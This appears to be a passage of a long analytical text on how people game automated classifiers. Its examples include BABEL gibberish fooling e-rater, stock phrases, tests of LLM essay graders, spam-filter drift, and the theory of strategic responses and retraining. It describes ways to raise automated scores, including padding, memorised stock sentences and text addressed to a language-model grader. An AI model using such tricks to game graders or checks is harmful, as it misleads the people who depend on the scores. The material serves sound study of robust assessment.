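Filters can also catch honest writers. e-rater used to reject essays of more than 800 words as a precaution against padding. When ETS reviewed the GRE essays this rule had flagged, it found that most were between 800 and 1,000 words long. Human raters had given the top mark to 35% of the issue essays in that range and 74% of the argument essays. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words, and Perelman later used the extra length to his advantage.

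### BABEL

Perelman had already fooled e-rater by hand. In one essay, described by *Time*, he blamed high tuition fees on greedy teaching assistants with private jets and got the highest possible score. In *BABEL Generator*, he recalls the usual reply that an expert writer could fool a scorer but a student could not. He decided to try with another computer, which was less intelligent than any student.

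In 2014 he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, it produces an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences full of long, rare words. One essay included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The team met once a week and finished the program in only four weeks. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater, but BABEL's essays also got high marks from the three other scorers they could access.

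Perelman's team paid to use a practice website that marked GRE essays with e-rater. Perelman listed marks for 38 essays. BABEL wrote about 500 words at a time, so he made longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords.

| Length of the essay | Essays | Mark of 4 | Mark of 5 | Mark of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 899 words | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
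| 900 to 999 words | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

All but one of the essays that scored a 6 were over 900 words long. Content doesn't explain this pattern, because all 38 essays were equally meaningless. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got no score because it exceeded the new limit. One of the website's automatic comments praised a meaningless essay for its "clear and insightful position on the issue".

The practice website had no human rater. Perelman describes e-rater as producing one of the two scores for each GRE essay, but under the rule ETS adopted in 2008, e-rater's score is used only to check the human rater's. In the actual exam, a BABEL essay that e-rater scored 6 would have gone to a second human rater. His results are therefore evidence about e-rater, but little evidence that such an essay would score well on the GRE.

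### A detector, and whether it answered the criticism

ETS responded by developing a detector for BABEL-generated essays. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions. A 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new grammar and coherence features gave somewhat lower marks on several tasks, but they were still far too high.

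Cahill and colleagues then trained a second classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores. It used only features e-rater already computed, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it had not seen in training. The vocabulary values of the BABEL essays did not overlap with those of the real essays. But e-rater's scoring formula adds up weighted values, so a value beyond anything a person would write still raises the score.

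They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90, according to their detailed results (the 76 in their abstract is the count for one of the five tasks). Human raters had given nearly all of these the lowest mark or none. One flagged essay referred to a reading passage as "the perusing entry", as if the writer had swapped ordinary words for rarer synonyms. The low number suggests that false alarms are rare and that hardly anybody submits anything like a BABEL essay.

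In his 2020 article, Perelman calls ETS's detector a solution in search of a problem, since no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room. He built BABEL to show that e-rater rewards long words and long essays regardless of meaning, and people can learn to write both. He argues that a detector trained on complete gibberish would almost certainly miss an ordinary essay with padding and memorised rare words. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had a similar limitation, since they recovered only from a trick that was already in their retraining data.

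Cahill and colleagues agree that a candidate is unlikely to produce such text, but they doubt that a smaller amount of nonsense would work as well. An earlier ETS experiment replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman replies that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither experiment covers the most important cases, in which a candidate with some preparation makes a weak essay much longer and more pompous.

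Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test that does not depend on examples from BABEL. It averages how closely all the words in an essay are related to each other in meaning. BABEL essays scored lower than real ones on all five tasks. On four of them, even the most coherent BABEL essays were only about as coherent as the least coherent real ones. On the fifth, in which candidates summarise and compare two sources, the scores overlapped considerably. A test like this would be harder to get around by memorising a list of words, because the words would also have to suit the topic.

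### Stock phrases and a way to measure gaming

Memorised phrases are more practical in an exam than gibberish. Test researchers call wording "shell language" if it would fit almost any essay, such as "Having weighed the arguments on both sides of this complex question, I am convinced that the statement deserves careful examination." It adds length and correct grammar, and a candidate can learn it at home.

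Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a program to find shell language and ran it on over 200,000 GRE essays. The program worked well when they checked its results against the judgement of two scoring experts. They then used it to select essays for a second round of marking, and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original marks. They did find that the original marks were generally too generous, since the essays got lower marks the second time.

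This is some of the best evidence from real candidates, but it concerns the marks the GRE awarded, which came from human raters, with e-rater used at most as a check. Raters who had learned to ignore stock phrases would produce the same result even if those phrases raised e-rater's scores.

In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) proposed a way to test a scorer before anyone has a chance to game it. The tester has the program score real answers, changes every answer in the way a candidate might, then has the program score them again and compares the results. ETS has patented a procedure of this kind (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*).

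Higgins and Heilman applied the method to three open-source programs that had done best in a competition to score short answers. They tried making answers longer, reusing words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, some of these simple changes had a large effect, and some programs were much easier to fool than others. These differences could not be predicted from a program's design, so someone choosing a scorer would have to run such a test. Similarly, comparing spam filters on old mail had not shown which one was easier to beat.

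The method can only test tricks that the tester thinks of. It also measures how much a candidate could gain, but not how many candidates try.

### What candidates do

The evidence about real candidates is thinner, and most of it concerns memorised text. ETS found that e-rater gave GRE issue essays from China much higher marks than human raters did, by up to 0.6 standard deviations. In a passage that Perelman quotes, ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there had students memorise large chunks of text. A human rater may mark such a passage down for being slightly off topic, while e-rater scores it well for grammar and structure. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a tutor's blog post, cites a 2018 ETS report in which human raters found that stock text and wording copied from the question were common in essays from China.

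Coaching may not explain the whole gap. Perelman points out that the classroom version of e-rater finds only about 40% of mistakes with "a" and "the", which could favour native speakers of Mandarin even if they had memorised nothing. On essays analysing an argument, e-rater also gave African American candidates marks up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. So a difference between human and machine marks does not by itself show that a group is gaming the scorer.

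Students used stock phrases before machines scored their essays. In placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, human readers found "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph, and saw at once that the students had been preparing for the test. Perelman worries that an automated scorer would reward such phrases, and that teachers would then have to teach them. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More E-Rater Notes* reproduces a related argument about fairness, that students who can afford a course will learn what e-rater measures, while poorer students will believe the official advice and work on their critical thinking.

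That argument is a plausible prediction about incentives, but it does not show how much coaching raises a mark. For the GRE, that also depends on the human rater.

### Language models as graders

Newer scorers use large language models, which can respond to what an answer says as well as to its length and spelling. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested one developed by their company, Acuity Insights. It scores short answers about how to handle situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a student project. A language model judges each answer for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression formula then combines these judgements into a mark from 1 to 5, using weights fitted to human marks, as e-rater does.

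Much as Higgins and Heilman had proposed, Walsh and Ivan took 545 real answers, averaging 54 words, and added text to them.

| Text added to each answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

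Repetition, the most successful trick in *Stumping E-Rater*, now lowered the mark. Newer technology alone does not explain this, because Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier scorer, also based on a neural network, where copying the answer raised marks by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Padding made no difference, even when it lengthened answers by 77%. Answers to the wrong question scored much lower. Spelling errors hardly affected the mark until about a third of the characters were wrong, as the company intended, because it is not testing spelling.

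Only the stock sentence helped, and only a little. It is also the hardest change to classify as gaming, because a promise to be respectful is a relevant answer to a question about handling a quarrel, and a human rater might well give it credit too. But a candidate can memorise the sentence and add it to every answer without being any more respectful. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and say that stock phrases need more study, alone and in combination. They also chose all the changes in advance, so nobody could study the scorer and look for its weaknesses, as Powers and colleagues' writers did with e-rater.

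Full essays are a harder test. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) gave language models from OpenAI and Google the official marking guide and 1,545 essays from a trial of Estonia's school-leaving exams. Without any marked essays to learn from, the models gave marks that were comparable to those of human raters and tended to fall within the human range. As before, the agreement was on essays that nobody had written for a machine. Some students also did not take the trial seriously and handed in only a title or a poem.

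Karjus and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models scored fluent writing above deeper reasoning. If that holds for exam essays, candidates could still raise their marks with polished prose that has little content, even though crude padding no longer works. The evaluation by Karjus and colleagues also covered the risk that text addressed to the grader rather than to a reader could raise marks. They conclude that European law rules out fully automated marking of important exams, so a person must remain responsible for the result, much as on the GRE.

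Human raters help less when a language model has written the essay. Anyone can see that a BABEL essay is nonsense, but a model can now write a competent essay on a typical exam question. A high mark might be right for the text but give no information about the candidate's ability, which is what a university wants to know. A scorer that favours fluency would probably also overrate such essays. Candidates in a supervised exam can't use a model while they write, but they can memorise passages that one wrote beforehand.

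## How people's responses change what a feature says about the label

Spammers and exam candidates use different tricks, but both have to decide whether a change is worth the effort. Most theories of strategic adaptation start from that decision and leave out nearly everything specific to email or essays. This makes it possible to calculate when people's changes destroy a feature's information about the label and when they only shift the feature's values.

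### The best-response model

Take a person with features x who can make a change a, so that the classifier f receives x + a. The change costs c(a; x), which can depend on where the person starts. In the version Miller and colleagues use, people choose their best response:

```
best response = the change a that maximises  f(x + a) − c(a; x)
```

The cost c measures effort, money and the risk of getting caught in points of score, so that it can be compared with the benefit. Miller and colleagues define an approximate best response, which only has to achieve a given fraction of the largest possible net benefit. In the simplest case, every change is gaming and leaves the label as it was. If a change can also improve the label, its effect depends on how the features and the label are causally related.

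Most of the model's assumptions are in the cost function. Podimata describes two common kinds. In the first, the cost depends on the distance between the old features and the new. The second assigns a number to every set of features, and the cost of a change is the difference between the old number and the new. The second kind suits Hardt and colleagues' book example, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

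Which features people change also depends on whether each further change to a feature takes more effort than the last. If every unit of change takes the same effort, people gain most by working only on the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. If each unit takes more effort than the one before, they do better to spread their effort over several features.

### Pass marks and continuous scores

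The earlier essay formula adds 0.6 points for every hundred words and subtracts 0.1 for every spelling mistake, and the 400-word essay scored 2.9. If the pass mark is 3.0, the writer can pass by adding 17 words of padding or correcting one mistake.

Hardt and colleagues work out who changes their behaviour in such a case. People who would pass anyway change nothing. People who would fail make the easiest change that gets them through, but only if passing is worth more to them than the effort. Suppose that padding is the easiest change, and that passing is worth the effort of writing 100 extra words, which add 0.6 points. Everyone whose honest essay would score between 2.4 and 3.0 then pads it until it scores 3.0. A candidate at 2.2 doesn't pad because reaching 3.0 would take too much effort, and a candidate at 3.4 doesn't because they already pass.

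Afterwards there are no scores between 2.4 and 3.0, and a large group at exactly 3.0. A score of 2.2 or 3.4 indicates the same quality as before, but a score of 3.0 now covers essays that deserved anything from 2.4 to 3.0. Most spam filters also have a cutoff, since they either block a message or deliver it. The spammer selling watches could stop after three good words because a fourth would have gained nothing.

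With a continuous score, every extra point is worth something. If a university awards scholarships in proportion to marks, even the best candidates have a reason to add words, and they stop only when another hundred would take more effort than the extra 0.6 points are worth. Since candidates at every level do this, any word count can come to indicate something different about the label.

### One feature worked through

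Suppose an institution wants to predict a label y from a single feature x, where x = y + e. The feature might be essay length, with y as the quality of the essay and e as all the other reasons why essays differ in length. Let y and e be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Regression on honest data then gives:

```
weight = Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2
score  = x / 2
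mean squared error = 1 − 1/2 = 0.50
```

If an institution ignored the feature and predicted the average for everyone, its error would be 1, so using the feature halves the error.

Now suppose people start to want a higher score. Adding a to the feature raises the score by a/2. Suppose it also takes effort equivalent to a²/(2g) points of score, where g is the person's gaming ability. The net benefit is a/2 − a²/(2g), which is greatest when a = g/2. More generally, people add g times the feature's weight, which here is 1/2. Someone with g = 4 adds 2 to the feature, which raises the score by 1 and takes effort equivalent to 0.5.

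If everyone has g = 4, every score rises by 1. The old formula's scores are now too high, and its error goes up from 0.50 to 1.50. The institution can bring the error back to 0.50 just by subtracting 1 from every score. A feature value of 4 used to indicate a label of 2 and now indicates a label of 1, but the differences between people haven't changed.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, make the same point about equal gaming ability, and add that people may still spend a lot on gaming. In the example, everyone spends 0.5 on gaming and, after the correction, nobody has a higher score than before. Anyone who stopped would be worse off, because they would save 0.5 but lose a whole point.

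The outcome is worse if people differ. Let half of them have g = 2 and the other half g = 6, regardless of their labels. The average is still 4, but the variance of g is now 4 instead of 0. The first half add 1 to the feature and the second half add 3. Scores again rise by 1 on average, and the institution can again subtract 1. This time the error falls only to 0.75:

```
remaining error = −y/2 + e/2 + (g − 4)/4
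its variance    =  1/4 +  1/4 +  4/16  =  0.75
```

One correction for everybody is not enough when people differ in gaming ability (g). For example, one person with e = 0 might have a label of 1 and g = 2, while another with e = 0 has a label of 0 and g = 6. Without gaming, they would score 0.5 and 0, which is the right order. After gaming, they score 1 and 1.5, and subtracting the same amount from both still leaves the person with label 0 ahead.

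The institution can also refit the weight to the new data. The feature's variance has risen to 3, so the best weight falls to 1/3 and the error falls to 0.67.

| | Best prediction of the label when x = 4 | Error of the old formula | Error with a new intercept | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone has g = 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half have g = 2, half g = 6 | 0.67 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

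*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) divides this kind of error into two parts. One comes from using the data poorly, and refitting removes it. The other comes from information the data no longer contain. In the example, using the wrong weight accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.75 error. No formula that multiplies x by a weight and adds a constant can remove the remaining 0.67.

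The variance of the feature now has three equal parts, from the label, the noise and gaming, so the refitted score measures how good people are at gaming exactly as well as it measures the label. A weight of 1/3 gives people less reason to game than a weight of 1/2 did, so the data will change again and 0.67 is not the final figure.

### Muddled information

The distinction between gaming ability and what people would do anyway comes from economic research that includes *Muddled Information* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik. The "natural action" is their term for the feature value a person would have without any incentive. In older theories of signalling, people could exaggerate without misleading anyone, provided that those with more of the desired quality also found it easier to send a strong signal. The best people then sent the strongest signals, so an observer could still rank everyone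 correctly. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability, but the observer sees only one number and can't tell whether a high value comes from a high natural action or a lot of gaming.

They show that as the stakes rise, the number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. In the worked example, doubling the value of each point doubles the gaming, so people who added 1 or 3 points now add 2 or 6. Even with a corrected intercept, the old weight of 1/2 gives an error of 1.50, which is worse than ignoring the feature. Refitting reduces the error to 0.83. Two thirds of the feature's variance now comes from gaming and only a sixth from the label.

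The stakes can also rise when someone else starts using the same information. Frankel and Kartik point out that people's actions can become less informative to existing observers when new observers see them too. For example, if landlords begin to check credit scores, borrowers have more reason to improve their scores, which may then become less useful to the banks that already relied on them.

Gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik describe it in their 2020 slides, includes a person's skill, how much they stand to gain and how willing they are to cheat. Money and spare time would have the same effect in the model, since both make it easier to change a feature.

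Credit scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes how borrowers can lower this share by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default. A low share may then mean that someone borrows little, or that they have spread their spending to improve their score. The article also quotes the opinion of Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, that scoring models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically".

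When people differ in their ability to game a feature, gaming destroys information about the label that would survive if everyone gamed equally. This result assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to the label, but often the two are related. Frankel and Kartik suggest that pupils from better-off families may have both better schooling and more help preparing for tests, while sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

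If gaming ability in the worked example has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, the refitted error is 0.44, lower than the 0.50 before anyone gamed, because the amount of gaming is now evidence about the label. With a correlation of −0.5, the error is 0.88 and the feature is nearly useless. Björkegren and colleagues found in a simulation that manipulation can improve predictions when the right people find it easier. An institution would need to know which case it is in, but it can't learn this from data collected before deployment, because nobody was gaming yet.

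### When only some people game

The model assumes that everyone responds to the classifier, but the spam archives showed that many senders ignored the filters. In the worked example, a classifier does not always do better when fewer people game it.

Suppose that half of the people do nothing (g = 0) and the other half have g = 4. Gaming ability then has a variance of 4, and the errors are the same as before, 0.75 with a new intercept and 0.67 after refitting. If only one person in ten games the rule, the refitted error is 0.58. It is also 0.58 if nine in ten do, because a rule that allows for gaming then misjudges the one in ten who doesn't. If everyone does, the error returns to 0.50.

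This holds because people add the same amount to whatever they had before. If every family instead filled its attic with books, the number of books would indicate little more than the size of the attic.

### What happened when people knew the rule

Björkegren and colleagues tested how people respond to a real classifier in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as lending apps there do to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text they sent. In other weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them, based on their phone use, as having a characteristic such as a high income.

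People changed the behaviours they were paid to change, but changed some much more than others. Each cent of reward led to about 25 more texts, but raised the number of people they called during working hours by only about 0.5. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Simple averages were easier to change than measures of how much a person's calls varied in length.

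People also differed in gaming ability, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times easier to game than those at the 10th. This is direct evidence for the condition that causes information loss in Frankel and Kartik's model, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how much is lost. The loss also depends on how large the changes from gaming are compared with the ordinary differences between people.

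Björkegren and colleagues also varied how much participants knew about the rule, and disclosing it cut the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Some of those models were weak even without gaming, since phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income. The researchers had also told participants how they could change each behaviour, to imitate what people would learn over a longer time, so the experiment probably shows more skilful gaming than a new app would face in its first weeks.

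### People who misjudge the rule

Even people who know a rule may not respond to it well. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) describes a study in which 100 Americans saw a chart with the true weights of an admissions classifier. They had to divide ten hours of preparation between parts of a relative's college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

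| | Participants | Found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the parts had unequal weights, people spent too little time on the most important one. With two parts, the best division was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but people spent on average about two hours too few on the résumé. With four parts, they spent about four hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best division gave it none.

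The table makes the two-part answers look worse than they were. A split of eight hours and two is best only if the résumé has between two thirds and five sixths of the weight. For any weight in that range, a split of six hours and four would still have achieved more than 90% of the possible gain, so most of these people were approximate best responders in Miller and colleagues' sense. The four-part answers are harder to defend. Participants were paid by the hour and spent only about five and a half minutes on the whole survey, and a real applicant would have more reason to get the split right.

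Such errors can do as much damage as differences in ability. Suppose everyone in the worked example has g = 4, but half of them think the weight is 1/4 and the other half think it is 3/4. They add 1 and 3 to the feature, the same amounts as people with g = 2 and g = 6, and the error after refitting is again 0.67. If only some candidates can pay for a course that explains an essay scorer, the feature will partly measure who took the course, even if all the candidates have the same ability to game the scorer.

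When there is a pass mark, some people who misjudge the weights stop short of it, and others do far more than necessary. Some give up although they could have passed, and some make an effort although they had already passed. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can help or harm the institution. They help if they mostly keep unqualified people out, but harm it if many of those who fall short are qualified.

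*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds three habits from behavioural economics. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, judge results against their own expectations, and exaggerate small chances. An institution that assumes candidates are perfectly rational can therefore defend itself too much or too little. In the essay example, it might expect everyone just below the pass mark to add 0.6 points of padding, and raise the mark from 3.0 to 3.6 to compensate. A candidate whose honest essay scores 3.2 and who can't bring herself to pad it now fails. If fear of failing makes candidates pad more than expected, some who should fail will still pass. Lv and colleagues built these habits into simulated responses, so their results show how the habits would harm a classifier's performance, but not how common they are among applicants.

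### People who ask a chatbot

Podimata notes that there is no standard model of people who know only part of a rule. Many of these people may now ask a language model what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this for five kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and law school admissions. In each case, 1,000 simulated people described themselves to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 and followed its advice on where to put their effort. The language models did not have the classifier's formula.

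On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the best-response model predicted, and in some cases more. It could exceed the prediction because the simulated best responders used only a linear approximation of the rule, on the assumption that real people could not work out a complicated one. Individual advice matched the theory less closely, since it varied more from person to person and spread effort more evenly over the features.

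These results suggest that hiding a rule gives less protection than it appeared to in Kenya. The features may explain the difference. A chatbot can easily guess that a lender considers income and debt. It would have more trouble guessing that calls to people outside one's contact list count as evidence against a high income, as they did in one of Björkegren and colleagues' models.

Chatbots could also make people more alike in how well they understand a rule. The worked example implies that a feature would then keep more of its information about the label. But Xie and colleagues' simulated people all asked for advice and followed it exactly. Real applicants will differ in whether they ask, what they ask and how much of the advice they can follow.

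## Why retraining for gradual drift falls behind

When a classifier becomes less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that companies commonly do this on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence about when more sophisticated methods work better. Companies must also decide how much old data to use. The theory behind that decision assumes gradual drift, meaning that the relation between the features and the label changes only a little from one example to the next. Spammers and exam candidates can change that relation much faster, often in response to the retrained classifier.

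### How much old data to use

A rule fitted to a few recent examples partly reflects chance patterns in those examples. Using more examples reduces this error, but the added ones are older and may come from a time when the features meant something else. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, treat these as two errors and look for the amount of data that keeps their sum small.

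Suppose a developer trains on the n most recent examples, called the window. Let Δ be the most that the probability of any combination of features and label can change from one example to the next. Let d be the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of the kind of rule being trained. It is the largest number of cases for which rules of that kind could fit every possible set of labels. For a pass-or-fail rule that adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, d is the number of features plus one, so a rule with nine features has d = 10.

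The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and complex rules need more examples than simple ones. The error from stale data grows with the age of the oldest example, since n steps of at most Δ can add up to nΔ. The window is about right when the two are equal:

```
error from limited data ≈ √(d/n)
error from stale data   ≈ nΔ

√(d/n) = nΔ   →   n³ = d/Δ²   →   n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3)

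each error is then nΔ = (dΔ)^(1/3)
```

With d = 10 and Δ = one in a million, the window should hold about 21,500 examples. Each error is then about 0.02, or two mistakes per hundred cases beyond those the best rule of this kind would make. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to how the errors grow than to their exact size.

| Examples in the window | Error from limited data | Error from stale data | Total |
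|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 21,500 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

A developer who kept 100,000 examples would do slightly worse than one who kept 1,000. If the relation changed a thousand times faster, the best window would shrink to about 215 examples and each error would rise to about 0.22.

For a spam filter that receives 1,000 labelled messages a day, a Δ of one in a million allows a change of 0.1 percentage points a day, and the best window covers about three weeks. Using that window seems sensible as long as nobody is trying to get past the filter.

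### Where the assumption came from

*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a learner that judges one case at a time and finds out the right answer after each. If the correct rule could switch at random between two opposites, the learner could never do better than guess. Helmbold and Long therefore assumed that the rule changes slowly, so that the old and new versions disagree on a randomly drawn case with a probability of at most Δ. They proved that the learner can do well by ignoring all cases before a certain point and using whichever rule has made the fewest mistakes since.

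Their main result is for clean data, where some available rule is always exactly right. The error then grows only with the square root of dΔ, apart from a logarithmic factor, which would be about 0.003 in the example above. Essay quality and spam are messier. When no available rule is perfect, Helmbold and Long found that the error grows with the cube root of dΔ instead, again with a logarithmic factor.

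*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) let the mix of cases change too, "slowly but continually". *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) then showed that, in general, no algorithm can do much better than an extra error that grows with the cube root of the drift rate. To guarantee an extra error of at most ε, the drift per example can be at most of order ε³/d, so halving this extra error requires drift to be eight times slower.

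These bounds can be too pessimistic because they count every change in the data, even those that don't affect the rule. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* proves a similar bound that counts only changes in how well the available rules perform. In one of its examples, two sets of data hardly overlap but differ only in a feature that none of the rules use, so the bound counts no drift between them. Likewise, an essay scorer that ignores the topic would lose no accuracy if candidates were asked about new subjects, provided the other features kept their meaning.

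### Noticing that something has changed

Mazzetto and Upfal call it unrealistic to assume that anybody knows Δ in practice. Their algorithm starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares how the rules perform on the shorter and longer windows. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed and the algorithm stops. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would have guaranteed, although it never estimates the drift.

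Other methods are older and simpler. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes one borrowed from factory quality control. The program tracks the classifier's error rate and its standard deviation, and stores the values from when their sum was lowest. Suppose those values were an error rate of 5% over 1,000 messages and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The program issues a warning when the current sum reaches 6.4%, which is two of those standard deviations above 5%, and signals drift at 7.1%, which is three above. Another method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

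Such methods let a developer use a long window in quiet periods and a short one after a change. But after a sudden change, even a developer who knew exactly when it happened and discarded all earlier data would have very few examples to train on. With d = 10, the error from limited data is about 0.32 after 100 new labels and 0.10 after 1,000. It takes 21,500 labels to get back to 0.02.

Discarding old data can also make a classifier less accurate. Gama and colleagues warn that recent data are not always the most relevant, for example when earlier patterns recur. In Guerra and colleagues' spam archive, very old tricks kept turning up alongside new ones, and a filter trained without the older spam would have been worse at catching the old ones.

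### Changes that follow a release

A sudden change can fit this theory badly. In the invented mailbox, spammers added "meeting" to 190 of 1,000 messages, which changed the data by 0.19. A spammer with new software could make that change overnight, but gradual drift of one in a million per example would need at least 190,000 examples, or more than six months at 1,000 a day.

Suppose the filter retrains every day on its latest 21,500 messages. On the first morning, nearly all of them date from before the change, and "meeting" still counts strongly in a message's favour. The word becomes neutral only when it appears in 32% of the spam in the window, the same share as in legitimate mail. For that to happen, about 64% of the window has to be new, which takes about 13,800 messages, or two weeks. If the spammers switch words every ten days, the filter will still be treating each word as a sign of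 legitimate mail when they abandon it.

Some methods can cope with sudden change alone. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni studied changes that are arbitrarily large but infrequent, which leave time to recover between them, in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*. Strategic adaptation is worse because recovering from one change can cause the next. Once the filter has learned about "meeting", the word no longer helps the spammers, so they have a reason to look for another.

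Most of the older theory rules out drift that responds freely to the classifier. In Helmbold and Long's model, an adversary chooses the whole sequence of changes before anyone draws a single example, so nothing the learner does can affect it. Kuh, Petsche and Rivest's *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes* also has an adversary who changes the right answers. According to Helmbold and Long, the adversary in many of that paper's main results has seen the learner's earlier examples, but the rate of change is still capped. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticises most drift detectors for treating drift as independent of the classifier in use. Adversarial drift depends on that classifier, affects only the malicious cases and is aimed at making the classifier fail.

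The timing also creates a problem for testing. Before a release, developers usually check the new classifier on their latest data, but people produced those data in response to the old one. Testing on them can show whether the new classifier handles the tricks people use now, but not what people will do next. Helmbold and Long use a loosely similar example in one of their proofs. A water truck drives along a dusty road, and nobody knows whether it is spraying or empty. Points ahead of the truck are dry either way, so however many somebody checks, they can't tell until they look at a point it has passed.

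Changes that a model causes occur alongside changes that would have happened anyway. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives population ageing as an example of the second kind. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary drift detector reacts to both in the same way, and proposes an experiment to distinguish them. For a while, a program assigns predictions in an arbitrary pattern regardless of the evidence, for example accepting cases in one range of a feature and rejecting those in another. Then it swaps the two. If a type of case becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it received, the predictions are probably the cause.

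The method worked well on simulated data, although it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect. Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated the effect because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected it. Using the method on an exam would be hard to defend, because some candidates would get marks that had nothing to do with their answers. Mixing a few arbitrary predictions in with the normal ones reduces the harm but makes the effect harder to detect.

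### Waiting for labels

The analysis so far has assumed that each label arrives as soon as the filter makes its prediction. In fraud detection, labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). At 1,000 cases a day and a Δ of one in a million, a 90-day delay can add 0.09 to the error from stale data, which is twice the total error in the earlier example. If fraudsters change their methods every two months, any label that arrives after three months applies to a method they have already dropped.

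In the meantime, some developers monitor the features, which are available immediately. This can show that people have started to write longer essays, but not whether those essays are any better. A change in what the features indicate will go unnoticed if the features themselves look the same as before. In the mailbox, the sudden rise in messages containing "meeting" would have set off an alarm, but an office that had started to hold more meetings would have set off the same one.

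Some labels never arrive. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a recipient may never label a message that goes straight to the spam folder. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that random delays make accuracy estimates out of date, whereas labels that depend on the classifier's own decisions make them biased. Drift detectors that monitor the error rate have the same weakness, since they only use cases whose labels are known.

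Even after the labels arrive and somebody decides to retrain, the old classifier stays in use until its replacement is ready. *When to Retrain* points out that theories of when retraining is worthwhile typically leave out this interval.

### Memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English

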